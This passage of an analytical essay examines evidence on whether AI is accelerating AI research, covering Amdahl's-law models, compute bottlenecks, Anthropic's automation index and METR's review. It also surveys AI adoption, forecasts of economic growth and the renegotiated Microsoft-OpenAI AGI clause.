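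In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates all of the research, but an explosion can still happen if companies reduce people's share of it fast enough. Under Amdahl's law, halving that share doubles the limit on the speed-up, whether the share falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation by combining the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. He infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research that people still do. This gives capability returns of 3.45, above the required 1, though the range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below 1. He assumes that METR's tasks, which have clear goals, resemble AI research as a whole. Choosing a research direction rarely has a clear goal, so the real figure may be lower.

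Efficiency is the tighter constraint, at 1.07. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges he considers plausible, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support a precise figure. The results depend heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for this rate produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

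### Whether experiments need too much computing power

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs automated researchers but not the computing power their experiments would use. Including both could change the answer. If a million automated researchers have to share the chips that a thousand people used, most of them may spend their time waiting for a turn.

How serious this is depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, research effort and computing power are substitutes, and a company with plenty of researchers can manage with fewer chips by choosing its experiments better. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding chips eventually achieves almost nothing.

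In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider what happens once AI can fully replace human researchers. If thinking and computing power are substitutes, the condition for an explosion is still that *r* is above 1. If they are complements, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since progress would then explode even with a fixed human staff.

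They estimated the elasticity from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 but contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by using a lot more of it per researcher, that suggests the two are substitutes. This first method gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

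Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that researchers need to test ideas on models close to the largest size, which had grown enormously. They replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still shifted their spending from staff to computing. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

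The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. The first method's results varied more than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they say that all their checks gave similar results. When they changed how they calculated the price of computing power, its estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave an estimate of 1.49, with a margin of error that included values below 1. The second method always gave a figure close to zero or below it.

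The data on computing power are also weak. Based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10%. The two estimates may use different definitions of training. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both of Whitfill and Wu's results could be wrong.

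In reply to the compute objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for experiments and training runs. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many tests on models of that ability. This is a good answer if tests on those models remain informative, but not if researchers have to test ideas at the current frontier, because the company would also use the better algorithms to push the frontier forward. Whitfill and Wu note that the number of frontier-scale experiments would then stay the same.

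A shortage of chips for training could have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, at a factor of about 2.5 a year compared with 1.5. Some improvements may therefore help only when a company trains a larger model. In an extreme version of this idea, a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but improving the algorithms stops helping once their quality equals the compute. With 100 units of compute, raising the quality from 10 to 100 would multiply capability by ten, but raising it further would achieve nothing until the company bought more chips.

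The speedup from AI could also end because AI helps with some parts of research more than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a process that needs two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the cost and AI makes one of them free, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that fade, since some parts of training have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. The acceleration would continue only if AI started improving the other parts as well.

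Cunningham and colleagues, like Narayanan, think AI progress is most likely to speed up in work that a computer can easily check, but they also see ways for it to spread to other work. For example, a system that improves algorithms might discover a method that learns from much less data, which would help in every field.

### How much AI contributes so far

Most of the public evidence comes from companies describing their own work. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from an American policy research centre, calls this information patchy and voluntary. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have really automated. The main measurements from 2026 are as follows:

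| Measurement | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Self-reported |
| Lines of code each Anthropic engineer merges per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Self-reported |
| How often Claude makes better research decisions than human researchers | 64% for Mythos Preview in April, 50% for models released in 2025 | Self-reported |
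| Productivity gain from AI at Anthropic | About 4 times | Self-reported, from a staff survey |
| Productivity gain among technical workers in general | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' own estimates in a METR survey |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding AI | Up 100-fold in the six months to July | Self-reported |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | About twice that of March 2024 to October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's internal data |

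The first row comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to rate its work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, Claude "leads", which means that it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and none is at AL5.

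If the 26% is the *f* in Amdahl's law, the speed-up is at most 1.35 times. The effect could be smaller because people still have to supervise the work that Claude leads, or larger because AI speeds up much of the other work too. The index therefore measures how quickly Anthropic is handing over tasks, but not how much faster its research goes.

Outsiders cannot check the index either. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic divided its research into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by staff time, but published only the totals. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. If Anthropic and other companies used the same list of tasks, readers could at least compare the companies. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* offers a first version of such a list,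 with more than 60 tasks, each rated from 0 to 5.

The fourfold productivity gain is probably too high, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Even if it were accurate, it would not mean AI progress was four times faster, since faster workers still share the same chips. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strongly disputes this, with a guess that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster.

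METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled supports Redwood's view, since nobody claims that AI has made Anthropic's staff 40 times more productive. Some of the increase had causes other than AI, but probably not enough of it for Anthropic's earlier estimate to be right.

METR spent August to October inside Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR interviewed staff and saw test scores for unreleased models. A summary by Globaia adds that the doubling applies to well-specified tasks and that METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, which would put AI's own effect at a factor of 1.7 or 1.8. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation.

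Globaia also reports that the gain came mainly from AI helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". This fits Anthropic's index, in which AI collaborates on most tasks and fully controls none.

METR's finding is the best evidence available, because METR is independent and saw data that no other outsider has. But readers can't check much of it. METR says in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative, and that this evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies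 how to go faster.

The removals matter most for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop it, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind this conclusion. Mowshowitz also thinks that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but this goes well beyond the evidence. A doubled pace shows that AI is helping, but not whether the next model will help enough to more than offset harder problems.

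### What the Epoch Capabilities Index shows

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into a single score, so it can track progress after AI has mastered individual tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Around the same time, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and put more emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. Such changes in method can speed up progress without any feedback loop, so an acceleration alone is weak evidence that AI is improving itself.

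Progress then stayed close to linear for about two years. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines Anthropic's own version of the index, which rose by about 15.5 points a year until Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. The size of the speedup after that depends on where the analyst starts the new trend. Growth is 1.86 times faster than before if the trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times faster if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6.

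Such a large difference shows that a few recent models are weak evidence. One unusually good model at the end of a series could look like a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. He relies on the unreleased models that METR saw. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. If those models are typical of what Anthropic is now building, the acceleration has lasted longer than a single release.

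### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI to estimate how strong the feedback would have to be to sustain itself. They estimate from past data that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that each further doubling of efficiency requires doubling research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, or roughly a 15% increase for each point.

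Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point adds in practice by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers little or no help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. This is a gain of about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the same 16 points would have made research more than nine times as productive. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough, even with a productivity figure they believe is too high.

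This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed pace of algorithmic progress. They use a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. With the higher figure, the requirement in their formula falls from 15% to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. But if the true productivity gain was only twofold, each point added just 4%, which is too little for the loop under either estimate.

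An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from each point is rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Early models could not do any useful research, so slightly better ones did not help researchers. The surge in OpenAI's use of coding AI suggests that its researchers now find the models much more valuable, although cheap access could explain some of the surge.

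Cunningham and colleagues also hold the number of chips fixed in their calculation. A company whose better models bring in more money can buy more chips, so progress could keep accelerating even if software improvements alone were not enough. They leave this effect out partly because it works more slowly than changes in software.

Better measurements could narrow the disagreement considerably. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, more than all his other inputs combined. Past spending cannot settle the dispute over compute, because it doesn't show what researchers would do with far more labour and the same chips. Companies could find out by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI workers to make this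 cheaper. A survey would be cheaper still, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

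## How quickly new capabilities change work and the economy

Even if AI is speeding up AI research, hospitals, law firms and shops may change more slowly. At the start of 2026, most firms in a large survey reported that AI had made no difference to their productivity, although it could already write software and solve hard mathematical problems. One explanation is that organisations are slow to adapt, and could get much more out of existing AI if they rearranged their work around it. The other is that AI still lacks abilities that ordinary jobs require, so it is less useful to firms than its test scores suggest.

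AGI matters much more to the economy if missing abilities are the obstacle to adoption, as the second explanation holds. AGI would supply those abilities, and adoption could then be very fast. If organisations are the obstacle, adoption of a more capable system would still depend on the same slow changes as adoption of current ones.

### The historical case for slow adoption

In 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the large gains required a new factory layout. An owner whose steam-powered factory still worked had little reason to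 tear it down, so adoption depended partly on how quickly old buildings and machines wore out.

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* defines this as a technology with many uses, much room for improvement and wide effects on the rest of society. Writing, steam power and railways are other examples. People need special skills to get the most out of such a technology, and those skills spread later than the invention. Productivity often falls at first while people learn them.

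Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 chairs a month, and their employer moves ten of them to redesigning the workshop around new machines. Output falls to 900 chairs with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The redesign produces valuable plans, training and new routines, but the statistics mostly leave out such things. Once the redesign is finished and all 100 people are making chairs again, output might rise to 1,300. Poor productivity figures in the early years are therefore weak evidence against a technology, since both useless and transformative technologies can produce them.

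One growth forecast that Cunningham (2025) summarises relies on this history. It assumes that productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when about half of businesses have adopted the technology. The rule is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about which breakthrough to count from. Counting from AlexNet in 2012 puts the start of the boom in 2032, while counting from ChatGPT puts it in 2042.

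### Patel's reply

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks that people use slow diffusion as an excuse ("cope") for abilities that the models lack. Companies hire people all the time, even though they can't easily tell which applicants are good and a bad hire is expensive. A digital worker with human abilities would be much easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and pick up the skills of the copies already working there. A company that was happy with one could start another exactly like it.

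Patel borrows a comparison from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy almost immediately, and that AGI could do the same. Patel concludes that if models were at that level, companies would already be spending trillions of dollars a year on them, because the world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions.

In a June 2025 essay, Patel (2025) argued that the main ability AI models lack is learning on the job. He had spent more than 100 hours building AI tools for his podcast to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. A human editor who starts at that level improves over the following months, but a model does not retain what it has learned about his preferences after the session ends. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each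 student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong. He still employed a person for the transcripts, and guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI stopped improving.

More training does not easily solve this problem. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and her job involves many other small judgements that change from day to day. A firm would have to build separate training for each judgement, while a person learns them all by doing the work.

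Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's June essay that learning on the job is not what limits AI at most useful tasks. In his view, the models of the time fell short of human software engineers mainly because they got confused or acted badly over long stretches. Greenblatt therefore disagreed with Patel about which ability was missing, but agreed that abilities were missing. One of the people behind AI 2027 also replied, giving even odds that AI would learn as flexibly as people by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032, on the grounds that automated research would bring the solution sooner.

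Patel's argument is strong on how soon firms would start to use a human-level digital worker, but weaker on how soon the economy would change. A firm can hire one immigrant engineer without changing its departments, contracts or insurance, but it would have to change all three to replace its engineering department with digital workers. Many skilled immigrants also wait years for permission to practise medicine or law.

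Patel (2026) asked Dario Amodei the question in an interview, under the heading "Is diffusion cope?" According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei answered that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast, and that his company still has to do a lot of selling. Amodei and Patel could both be right about different firms.

The clearest way to tell whether organisations or AI's limited abilities are holding back its use would be to stop improving a model and keep it on sale for three years. If organisations are the obstacle, firms would keep finding new uses for the model throughout that time. If its abilities are the obstacle, use would level off within months and rise again only when a better model came out. No company is likely to run this experiment, but new firms offer a rough substitute because they have no old routines to replace. If existing AI could do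 most office jobs, start-ups in accounting or insurance should be able to grow large with hardly any staff.

AI companies are another useful case because they know their own products well and are eager to use them. Anthropic's index of its own research found no work that AI did without human involvement. Reluctant managers are unlikely to be the reason, so missing abilities explain much of the gap, at least in AI research. Hospitals and banks may be held back by both reluctant managers and missing abilities.

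### What surveys of firms show

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of firms whether they use AI. In late 2025, 18% did, or 32% when weighting firms by number of employees, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic. By July 2026, the share of firms had risen to 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

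The wording of the question matters a great deal. An older version asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods and services", which a manager might not think includes drafting emails. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the answers in November 2025 that the employment-weighted share was 11%, about a third of the 32% above, and had recently fallen. Other surveys of American businesses give much higher figures than the Census, as reported in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) and Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026).

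| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, July 2026 | A representative sample of American firms | 22% |
| US Chamber of Commerce, 2026 | American small businesses | 66% |
| National Bureau of Economic Research, November 2025 to January 2026 | Senior executives of American firms | 78% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2,473 former participants in its programme for small businesses | 86% |

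Some of the difference comes from who answers, since owners who have completed a Goldman Sachs business course are probably more ambitious than most. The figures also don't measure how much each firm uses AI. Only 15% of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their core operations, and 84% of those using it said it had not changed the size of their workforce.

The Census figures provide little support for even a simple forecast. Adoption of a new technology often follows a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then leveling off as nearly everyone adopts it. If *p* is the share of firms using AI, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) rises by the same amount every month on such a curve. It was −1.52 in November 2025, when 18% of firms used AI, and −1.27 in July 2026, when 22% did, a rise of about 0.031 a month. At that rate, it would reach zero, meaning half of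 firms use AI, about 40 months after July 2026, in late 2029. The share would reach 90% in about 2035.

Any number of curves fit two points, however, and small errors in those points change the forecast. If the true shares were 17.5% and 22.5%, the wait for 50% would be about 32 months, but if they were 18.5% and 21.5%, it would be about 55. The calculation also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. Even a perfect forecast would reveal little about the economy, because a yes-or-no question counts a firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot the same as one that has handed its accounts to AI agents.

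Mint reports that a survey tracker by Alex Bick and colleagues found that 12.1% of working-age Americans used generative AI at work every day in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later. Reasoning models appeared during that year and test scores rose quickly. If a lack of ability was all that held people back, the models must not have improved in the abilities workers needed. Patel would accept this, since he thinks models are becoming impressive much faster than they are becoming useful. Another possible explanation is that organisations had not yet changed how they work.

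The National Bureau of Economic Research survey covered executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of the firms used AI, but @IT reports that 89% saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years and more than 90% saw none on employment. The average productivity gain was 0.29%. The executives themselves used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it.

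The executives expected more from the next three years, predicting that productivity would rise by 1.4% on average and employment would fall by 0.7%. Klement (2026) notes in *High hopes* that optimists and sceptics can both find support in these answers. Most of the expected gain comes from a minority of firms, as 60% still predicted no effect on productivity. Executives are also guessing about tools that do not yet exist, so results from the past three years deserve more weight than the forecast.

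Large companies report a similar gap between use and results. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit remained at 37%. This suggests that buying agents is easier than making money from them, although the effects may have grown at firms that already had some.

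### From more code to more revenue

AI is strongest at software, so software development shows what happens after AI becomes capable. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared how much code developers wrote with how much software they released. According to their results, which MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, AI increased coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

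Amdahl's law can account for a gap of this size. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, releases would rise by 30% if coding had previously taken about 36% of the work behind each one. This is only an illustration, because it uses a 180% increase, the top of the range that the researchers found. The missing downloads have a different explanation. People have limited time and attention for new software, however easily developers can make it.

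AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than the number of firms using AI. Anthropic's revenue grew to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, and Amodei told Patel that it had been growing roughly tenfold a year. He expected growth to slow during 2026, but it had not slowed much by the summer. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion at the end of July. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Both figures are uncertain, but even half their total would be a large rise on 2025.

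Much of this growth must come from firms that already use AI, since the Census share rose by only four percentage points in eight months. An agent that works on a program for hours uses far more computing than a chatbot that answers a question, and the customer pays for that computing. Revenue is therefore a better guide to how heavily customers use AI than the Census question, which measures how widely AI has spread.

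Patel himself also uses revenue as a test. He wrote in December 2025 that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below what real digital workers would earn. The gap was actually about three orders of magnitude, since Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of about $30 billion at the time, compared with $30 trillion in wages. If the 2026 reports are right, the gap had narrowed to a factor of about 220. Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work, and they seem to be ahead of that schedule.

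But low revenue does not prove that AI lacks abilities. If several companies sold equally good digital accountants, competition would push the price towards the cost of running them, which could be a small fraction of an accountant's salary. Most of the benefit would then go to customers. High revenue is also imperfect evidence of ability, because start-ups can pay for AI with investors' money long before they have customers of their own.

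### Why the remaining tasks limit growth

Estimates of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Different assumptions about adoption explain some of this range. According to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), the OECD expects AI to add 0.2 to 0.4 points to annual productivity growth if firms adopt it slowly, and up to 1.3 points if AI is more capable and spreads as fast as mobile phones did. Forecasters disagree much more about the tasks that AI cannot do.

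Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that tasks that remain hard to automate can hold back the whole economy. Charles Jones calls these tasks "weak links". When machines make other tasks cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on everything else. For example, farming became much more productive over the past two centuries, and food now takes a small part of most household budgets in rich countries. Further improvements in farming therefore do little for total growth.

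How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Korinek and colleagues, who include Charles Jones, use 0.5, which makes tasks complements. With that value, if labour is the only input and two groups of tasks each start with half of all spending, the cost of one unit of output is

(½ × √*c*₁ + ½ × √*c*₂)²

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two groups, both starting at 1. If AI makes the first group 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls to about 0.30 and each worker produces 3.3 times as much. The share of spending on AI's tasks falls from 50% to 9%. Making those tasks completely free would raise output to four times its original level and no further. More generally, if AI takes over a share *x* of tasks, output cannot rise above 1/(1 − *x*)² times its starting level. This is less severe than the 1/(1 − *f*) limit on a research project, because it allows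 some substitution between tasks.

With an elasticity of 2, the same hundredfold fall in cost would multiply output by about 50, and people would spend 99% of their money on tasks AI does. Most of the disagreement about weak links is therefore about the elasticity, which nobody has measured for an economy full of capable AI. Korinek and colleagues report that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and that Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume a value below 0.5.

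*Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* makes a related argument using economists' O-ring model, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, one bad step can ruin the whole product, so a brilliant worker among ordinary colleagues adds less than one might expect. The essay also notes that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more. This is weak evidence about AI, which could differ from people far more than they differ from one another and could also do many of the colleagues' steps. The essay makes an exception for work in which AI does not need to collaborate with people.

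Weak links limit how far output can rise, but output can still grow quickly before it reaches that limit. If the economy in the example above took ten years to reach its limit of four times the starting output, it would grow by about 15% a year. The limit also rises as AI learns more tasks, and it disappears if AI can do them all.

Epoch AI's GATE model (Erdil and colleagues, 2025) produces rapid growth because extra output pays for the computing power that automates more tasks, as in Erdil and Barnett's "general automation explosion". Automation can continue until it covers all tasks, so growth is limited mainly by how fast the economy can build chips and other equipment. Aghion, Jones and Jones also found that growth could become infinite in some versions of their model, when AI automates the production of ideas.

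Economists on both sides can therefore accept that tasks are complements. They disagree more about whether AI will learn physical work, how quickly firms can build the equipment and adopt new AI capabilities, and whether research feeds back into automation.

### Anthropic's scenarios and Clark's $44 trillion

Korinek and colleagues treat capability and adoption as separate inputs. They divide the economy into tasks and make assumptions about how much of the work AI will be able to affect in 2030, how much of that work people will use it for, and how much more productive it will make them. They then calculate the results for three scenarios.

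| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
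| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The third row is the product of the first two. In the model, AI that could affect 60% of work but was used for a third of that work would have the same effect as AI that could affect 20% and was used for all of it. The model can therefore show the effects of missing abilities or slow adoption by organisations, but not which of the two is limiting AI's impact. Korinek and colleagues set current adoption at 10%, below the Census figure, because firms that use AI do so for only some of their work.

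Weak links affect wages in the extreme scenario. Pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 33.6% higher, because workers such as builders and electricians do work that AI in the model cannot. Total labour income barely changes, and almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the extreme scenario in a lecture at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026. He said US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spread through the economy in the coming year, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) describes this as a rise of nearly 50% from the current $30.8 trillion.

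The working paper supports the number, but Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and say that they are not predictions. In this scenario, the economy grows 44%, from $30.8 trillion to $44.4 trillion. It would reach about $33.5 trillion without AI, so AI accounts for roughly $11 trillion of the $13.6 trillion increase. By 2030, AI can affect about 80% of knowledge work, and people use it for a little under half. Financial Express incorrectly reports that AI does almost all such work in this scenario.

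Clark mainly argued that AI would speed up science and invention, but this contributes almost nothing to the $44 trillion. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas only 0.6% by 2030, because research still has to wait for physical work such as experiments. Nearly all the growth comes from automating existing office work and building more capital. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of the effect on innovation is probably a lower bound, because their model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. If Clark is right about science, the $44 trillion figure could be too low given the scenario's assumptions. But those assumptions are very demanding. Firms would have to go from using AI for 10% of the work it can affect to 60% in three and a half years, while AI's abilities also grew rapidly.

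Anthropic has a commercial interest in dramatic forecasts, but it published its reviewers' objections. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026) reports that some economists thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Several doubted that jobs exposed to AI would shrink at all.

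Most forecasters expect an outcome much closer to the modest scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasts and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of 2.5%, compared with an official medium-term forecast of about 2%. Economists gave a 14% chance to extremely rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

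Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about AI's abilities, adoption and time savings, then entered their answers into the model. The median result was 5.3% growth in the year to January 2030, about twice what the public predicted in an earlier survey that asked about growth directly. Part of the difference may come from the timing of the surveys. People may also expect obstacles that the model omits, or they may not have worked out what their own views about AI imply for growth.

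Current economic data cannot show which scenario is right, because all three start from the same figures for mid-2026 and differ little until after 2027. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two would show how fast capabilities improve, how fast they spread and how much they raise productivity. A recession or another shock could hide AI's early effects on GDP. Records of which tasks firms give to AI and which of them it still fails at would be more informative.

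## Whether investment responds to AGI milestones

Investors must commit money before anyone knows which of these scenarios is right. If they thought AGI would determine the pace of everything after it, they would have good reason to write it into contracts, revalue shares and bonds when it seemed closer, and build data centres ahead of it. For years, the industry's best-known contract depended on AGI.

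### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology. Under what became known as the AGI clause, those rights did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI decided when it had built AGI. The Information reported that the two companies defined AGI by a threshold of $100 billion in profits. They could check whether that threshold had been met, but profit is a poor measure of a system's ability because it also depends on advertising and on what competitors charge for equally good systems.

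In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement that made a declaration of AGI harder and less important. Microsoft (2025) announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft's licence would now run to 2032 and include models built after AGI, so OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's access by declaring AGI. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, it had to keep its models below an agreed limit on computing power.

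OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and those payments would have ended once the expert panel verified AGI. At the annual revenue of almost $70 billion that Axios reported for OpenAI in September 2026, the panel's decision would have been worth about $14 billion a year. Microsoft's announcement did not include a definition of AGI for the panel to apply.

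The panel never had to decide, because on 27 April 2026 the companies replaced the main AGI conditions with fixed dates. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the new terms in the same words.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | To 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI could sell developers direct access to its models | Only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, until AGI | On any company's cloud |
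| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | To 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that the companies renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products on Amazon's cloud, which might have broken its contract with Microsoft. The decision to stop tying payments to progress is therefore weak evidence about how close either company thought AGI was.

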